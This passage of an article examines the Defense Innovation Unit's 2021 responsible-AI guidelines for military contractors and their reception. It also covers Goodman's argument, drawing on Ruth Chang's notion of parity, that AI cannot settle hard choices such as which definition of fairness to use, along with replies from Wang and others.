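Goodman discussed the guidelines with Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, whose article appeared the day after their release. According to the article's opening, which Currier (2021) reproduces in *The Department of Defense is issuing AI ethics guidelines for tech contractors*, the DIU would require outside developers to follow the guidelines for any AI they built for the military under its contracts, from personnel software to target recognition.

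Goodman told Heaven that the guidelines were more detailed than any others in the Defense Department or the rest of the US government. He and his colleagues had given them to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Department of Transportation. They were also talking to ethics groups at the Justice Department, the General Services Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. These contacts suggest interest but don't show that any of the agencies adopted the guidelines.

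VentureBeat (2021) noted that the guidelines did not address the use of autonomous weapons, which some ethicists and researchers oppose. Goodman said in the MIT interview that officials higher up decide the rules for such weapons, and that the guidelines make it easier to build AI that complies. This was a fair description of the DIU's authority, because the Defense Department has had a separate directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. But a contractor could therefore answer every question in the guidelines well while building a weapon that critics think nobody should build.

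Heaven also reported a charge of "ethics-washing" about the five principles rather than the guidelines. The Defense Innovation Board had counted Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher and a critic of military AI, among the experts it consulted. A spokesperson for her institute, AI Now, said she had attended one meeting, where she argued with board members, and was never meaningfully consulted. The spokesperson said that presenting her as a participant could suggest broad support that the principles did not have.

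Replying to the wider question of trust, Goodman said that some people would never accept ethics guidelines from the Defense Department because they found the idea paradoxical. He added that it was important to be realistic about what guidelines can do. This is a reasonable answer to someone who rejects all military AI, but it does not address the complaint about Whittaker, which concerned how the board had described its consultation.

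Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, raised a more practical objection in the same article. She thought guidelines could make a project more transparent to the people working on it, but some of the wording seemed to her too open to interpretation. A promise to minimise "unintended bias", for example, leaves open what happens to intended bias. Outsiders rarely have the security clearance to see how the military uses a system, so she wanted contracts to provide for independent auditors with that clearance.

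### The first year and the department's toolkit

The DIU's own report on the following year, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, supports Mitchell's concern. It recommended training defence staff to audit AI and added that, to the unit's knowledge, nobody in the defence enterprise had yet audited a deployed system. The military often lacked the people and tools to monitor a vendor's system, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves. The DIU's customers rarely set aside money for monitoring after deployment. The department was therefore least able to check the deployment questions.

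Eleven vendors tried the guidelines in 2022. The DIU estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours at each stage, depending on the project's risk, but some vendors' first answers were too short to assess. One vendor was reluctant to describe how it tested for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets about its algorithm. The DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted the metrics, not the source code, which was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to answer the question. The European dispute over credit scores depended on a similar distinction between a useful explanation and a full formula.

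Some companies were also unsure whether the guidelines were law. The DIU explained that they were programme recommendations, although a contract could require a company to complete the worksheets to the unit's satisfaction. The DIU considered the process successful if a team had identified and documented problems, even if it had not solved them, so a completed worksheet does not prove that a system is safe. This standard could encourage vendors to disclose weaknesses, which the DIU wanted them to do without fear of a legal penalty.

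The review found the guidelines useful for judging vendors. Companies that understood responsible AI well also tended to perform better overall, and the DIU suggested treating a bidder's plans for it as a sign of general competence. This is an impression rather than a measurement, because there were 11 vendors and no published scores. Applying the guidelines also took more staff than the DIU had hoped. Each project had a programme manager and a technical expert, supported by a dedicated team that included ethics specialists. Other military offices might not have similar staff.

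The guidelines had their widest influence through the *Responsible AI Toolkit*, released on 14 November 2023 by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates AI across the department. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* names the DIU's guidelines and worksheets as a foundation, alongside a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an engineering standard for ethical design. The toolkit covers some of the same questions as the guidelines in more detail. One CDAO questionnaire in it includes questions about who will audit the system, who can return it to an earlier version and who decides when to switch it off.

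In April 2025 FedTech (2025) reported that the toolkit was informing AI adoption across the government, and still described it as building on the DIU's work. An undated self-assessment in the CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* includes a question about whether military organisations are using the toolkit effectively. Neither source establishes whether the DIU itself still requires the 2021 worksheets in its contracts as of 2026.

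## Choices that AI cannot settle

Under the DIU's guidelines, a team could decide against building a particular system. In a philosophy paper from the same year, *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Goodman argued that some choices are beyond any AI system, however good. He still thought that AI already predicted better than people in many areas, and that people should hand over many of the decisions they now make. The exceptions are "hard choices", a term he took from Ruth Chang, who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence and gave him comments on the paper.

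### Apple pie and lemon sorbet

A choice can be hard in Chang's sense without being important. Choosing between Italy and Ethiopia for a holiday can be hard because each is better in some respects and neither is at least as good as the other overall. Marrying the person one loves is a bigger decision but can be an easy one.

Chang's main example is a choice of dessert in which only taste matters. A diner has tried the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and finds neither tastier than the other. The cook then adds whipped cream to the pie. The diner likes the pie better with cream, but still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, any improvement to the pie would have put it ahead. So they were not equal, and neither was better. Chang calls this the small improvement argument, and says the two desserts are "on a par".

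Chang argues that the diner has tasted both desserts and is the authority on what she finds tasty, so she has nothing left to learn and isn't just unsure of her own taste. The Hong Kong philosopher Kangyu Wang notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that a minority of philosophers think hard choices are always due to ignorance, though he disagrees with them.

Parity also differs from incommensurability, which Chang uses to mean the lack of a common unit. No unit measures both the pleasure of watching television and that of falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them. The desserts are also comparable. If they were incomparable, there could be no rational basis for choosing either, yet people facing a hard choice often rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option.

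According to Chang, people can create reasons when the world supplies no more of them. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she gave the example of choosing between law and philosophy. Someone who commits to philosophy gains a new reason to be a philosopher. A person could also "drift", taking up one career without really committing to it.

### From desserts to machine learning

On his conference poster, Goodman reduced his argument to five steps. With the reasoning between them filled in, it runs:

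1. Some options are on a par. People can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good.
2. A utility function gives each option a number for how desirable it is. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so a utility function cannot represent parity.
3. Machine learning needs an objective function, the single number that training raises or lowers. If the system's job is to find the best option for someone, Goodman treats its objective function as equivalent to that person's utility function.
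4. Machine learning therefore cannot resolve a choice between options that are on a par.
5. People can resolve such a choice by committing to one option.
6. The design of AI systems involves choices of this kind, such as which definition of fairness to use.
7. So there are choices that AI cannot settle and, Goodman adds, should not.

Goodman aimed the argument at two ambitious claims about AI. One is Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the proposal that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing a numerical reward over time. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can. The other is the stated aim of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". Goodman wrote that if Chang is right, hard choices will remain unsolved.

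He objects more specifically to computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to build machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn it by watching them choose. Suppose such a machine sees Alice choose apple pie over lemon sorbet. On the standard model, it can infer that she likes the pie at least as much as the sorbet. If it also learns that she prefers pie with cream to plain pie, it can predict that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet. If the desserts are on a par for her, neither inference is safe. She may also have created her reason for choosing the pie in the act of choosing it, in which case no earlier observation could have revealed it.

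This is a good argument against a guarantee, and Russell did describe his goal as "provably beneficial" AI, but it is a weaker argument against his method. A machine that is unsure what Alice wants still has reason to ask her, so it might leave a hard choice to her anyway. It would go wrong afterwards, by treating her answer as a preference she had held all along and applying it to other choices.

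Goodman also cited behavioural research in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked for them. People may rank two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing each. He thought this was compatible with human rationality only if a rational person's preferences need not be fully formed before she chooses. But one could also conclude that people in these experiments are not entirely rational. The research supports his claim that preferences are often unsettled in advance, but it does not show that the options were on a par.

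### Fairness as the test case

Goodman's example of a hard choice in AI design is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must be fair to both sexes. Some people think fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, while others care more about the outcomes for each group. He called fairness an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for ideas that people can dispute indefinitely with good arguments on each side. An art gallery can operate without an agreed definition of art, but a programmer needs a mathematical definition of fairness. Goodman cited a survey that found more than 21 such definitions.

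These definitions conflict. Suppose an algorithm gives each candidate either an 80 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of being good at the job, and these figures are accurate for both sexes. Of 100 men, 50 get the high score, and 40 of them are good candidates, as are 10 of the other 50. Of 100 women, 20 get the high score, and 16 of them are good candidates, as are 16 of the other 80. A score means the same thing for a man and a woman, but the good male candidates have an average score of 68 per cent and the good female candidates an average of 50.

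The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, outside special cases, no scoring system can avoid conflicts of this kind. Goodman relied on their theorem but misdescribed two of its conditions. He took them to be about the people an algorithm recommends or rejects, but they are about the people who actually are or are not good candidates. The mistake does not affect his point that designers have to give something up.

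Goodman then concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, which is the weak step in his argument. A company that has to sacrifice one definition to satisfy another may still have good reason to think one of them better for its purpose. To show this isn't so, he would need something like the whipped cream test, in which a small gain in one kind of fairness leaves the choice as open as before, and he doesn't offer one. One of the definitions, "fairness through unawareness", requires only that the algorithm not use a candidate's sex. Goodman and Flaxman had argued in 2016 that removing a sensitive variable achieves little when other data reveal it, which is a reason to rank that definition lower.

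Parity is also a relation between options for a single chooser, while disputes about fairness usually involve many people. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) acknowledged this difference and reinterpreted Chang's idea for groups with competing interests. They thought developers should look for hard choices early and resolve them through feedback, rather than make them on other people's behalf. Goodman cited an earlier version of their work as a different application of Chang's argument to AI.

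His practical conclusion, which doesn't depend on parity, is that somebody has to choose a definition of fairness before a machine can apply it, and that the data don't determine which one. Goodman suspected that research on fair algorithms had changed little in practice because organisations were reluctant to commit to a definition unless the law made them. He considered going along without deciding a moral failure when the stakes are high, and cited Hannah Arendt on Germans who went along with the Nazis without conviction. The description of his interview for Solid Gold Podcasts contains a milder version of the complaint, that organisations too often leave the framing of a problem to programmers and engineers.

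### Whether a machine could recognise a hard choice

A system trained with a single-number objective may still be able to recognise a hard choice, even though a single number cannot represent parity. The objective function measures how well the system performs its task, and that task need not be to score the options. Engineers could use an ordinary error score to train a classifier that sorts pairs of options into four groups (first better, second better, equal, on a par). Goodman's argument applies most directly to systems that choose by giving each option a score.

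Wang considers several ways to get around the problem. He uses "incommensurable" more broadly than Chang, for any two options when the chooser neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. One common technique lists every option that no other option beats on all counts, but this does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones. It would list both desserts, but also a piece of cake alongside preventing the Holocaust, because the cake is better in one respect.

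Wang suggests giving a system several scoring models, each with slightly different but acceptable priorities, and having it prefer one option to another only if every model scores it higher. Suppose one model gives the pie 6 and the sorbet 7, while another gives the pie 7 and the sorbet 6. If cream adds half a point to the pie in both, the first model still favors the sorbet and the second still favors the pie, though both score pie with cream above plain pie. The pie would have to improve by more than one point to beat the sorbet in both models. The system would thus pass the small improvement test, but Wang presents it as a concept and has not built it.

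Such a system would need suitable training data, but developers usually collect preferences by making people pick one of two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls this a basic flaw in current alignment methods and proposes letting people report that they cannot compare two options. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because most people would struggle to distinguish being unable to compare the options from being indifferent or uncertain.

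Goodman wrote before the release of ChatGPT and discussed only supervised and reinforcement learning. Large language models complicate matters further because a good chatbot can explain why a choice is hard and what is at stake on each side. Wang replies that the chatbot is predicting what people would say, not choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona. He says much the same of agents built on language models, but this is less convincing, since an agent that books the flight to Lisbon has in practice made the choice.

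Even a system that recognised hard choices could not always pass them to a person. A self-driving car must continually distribute risk among road users, and Wang points out that stopping to consult the driver each time would be dangerous. Handing choices back to people suits slower, rarer decisions, such as hiring.

### Chang's use of the paper and Wang's reply

Earlier in 2021, Chang had similarly criticised AI in the *New Statesman* for treating one of two options as better unless they are equally good. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), a book chapter, she cites Goodman for the view that hard choices place a "hard limit" on AI that makes decisions. But she treats the problem as one that designers can fix. Machines that choose for people are already in use and will spread, she argues, so they should be able to recognise a hard choice, stop and wait for human input.

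Her machine would not settle the choice, so she and Goodman agree that a person must. She also thinks parity requires more than the usual methods for handling uncertainty. If two options are incomparable, or nobody can know which is better, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin. But if they are on a par, she holds that this never justifies a coin flip. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin to choose between two holiday destinations.

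A machine might instead predict what its user would commit to. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang rejected this idea at an Oxford colloquium in February 2025 because a commitment, unlike a prediction, changes what a person values from then on. Kozlovski (2023) made a related point in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, without citing Goodman. He argued that it would be easy to write an algorithm that picks an option in a hard choice, but that people who relied on it would give up the power to shape who they are. This is a more careful claim than Goodman's statement that delegating such choices is "not only impossible" but also "unconscionable", since a machine can produce an answer even if, on Chang's theory, it cannot commit on someone's behalf.

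In his paper, presented at a 2026 conference, Wang replies directly to Goodman and Chang. He complains that neither explains why machines must recognise hard choices, when people have long accepted decisions from ordinary software that could not. Chang has since answered this in the Cherwell interview by comparing AI to well-meaning parents. Even if none of their choices for a child were bad, a child who always followed them would become the person the parents wanted. Wang also says that Goodman and Chang offer no constructive proposal, which is true of Goodman's paper but unfair to Chang. On whether AI can resolve a hard choice, Wang largely sides with Goodman. He argues that current systems cannot revise their own goals as people do, and that building systems that can might be dangerous.

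Chang is trying to put her proposal into practice. *The Parity Model*, a page from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes plans but no results for a one-year, publicly funded project that uses simplified models. In one application, a recruitment system would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee, and the committee's decision would also shape how the algorithm works in future.

The same page describes another early-stage project, led by Goodman, with Chang and Russell among the participants. It aims to develop personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior American and British commanders face, in war games and in the field, and help them decide based on their values. In 2021 Goodman had placed certain hard choices outside the scope of AI, so this is a change of emphasis, though commanders would still make the decisions. The page calls him Chief Innovation Officer at the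 US Department of Defense, a title that appears in none of his biographies.

### Talks in 2025 and 2026

According to his profile at the Institute for Ethics in AI, Goodman studies what AI can and should do, what it cannot or should not do, and how to tell the difference. The list of talks on his speakers' bureau's website is the best guide to how he now presents these questions to business audiences. The descriptions are promotional and contain little argument, and he may not have written them.

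As of February 2026, AAE Speakers advertised a talk on ethics with the warning that the greatest risk is that people "will become too AI-like" in how they think about value, optimization and decisions, rather than that AI will become too human-like. In the 2021 paper, Goodman had objected to treating human choice as the maximization of a number because he thought this model was false. The talk adds the worry that people might start to live by it.

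By October 2026 that talk was no longer on the list. All American Speakers now offers one called "Be Careful What You Optimize For", and another on AI agents, "Your Next Employee Might Be Software. Who Will Be Its Boss?" The description of the second presents the use of agents as a question of authority, permissions and accountability, including when an agent should seek help and who will notice if it pursues the wrong goal very effectively. A third talk gives a more optimistic view of delegation. It suggests that agents could make expert services affordable in cases such as a £250 dispute that a mediator would charge £10,000 to settle.

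The talk on agents is also meant to help managers define which decisions people must keep. Goodman's answer in the 2021 paper depended on whether the options were on a par. The talk description focuses instead on who has the authority to commit an organisation to a decision, a question that arises even when one option is plainly better.
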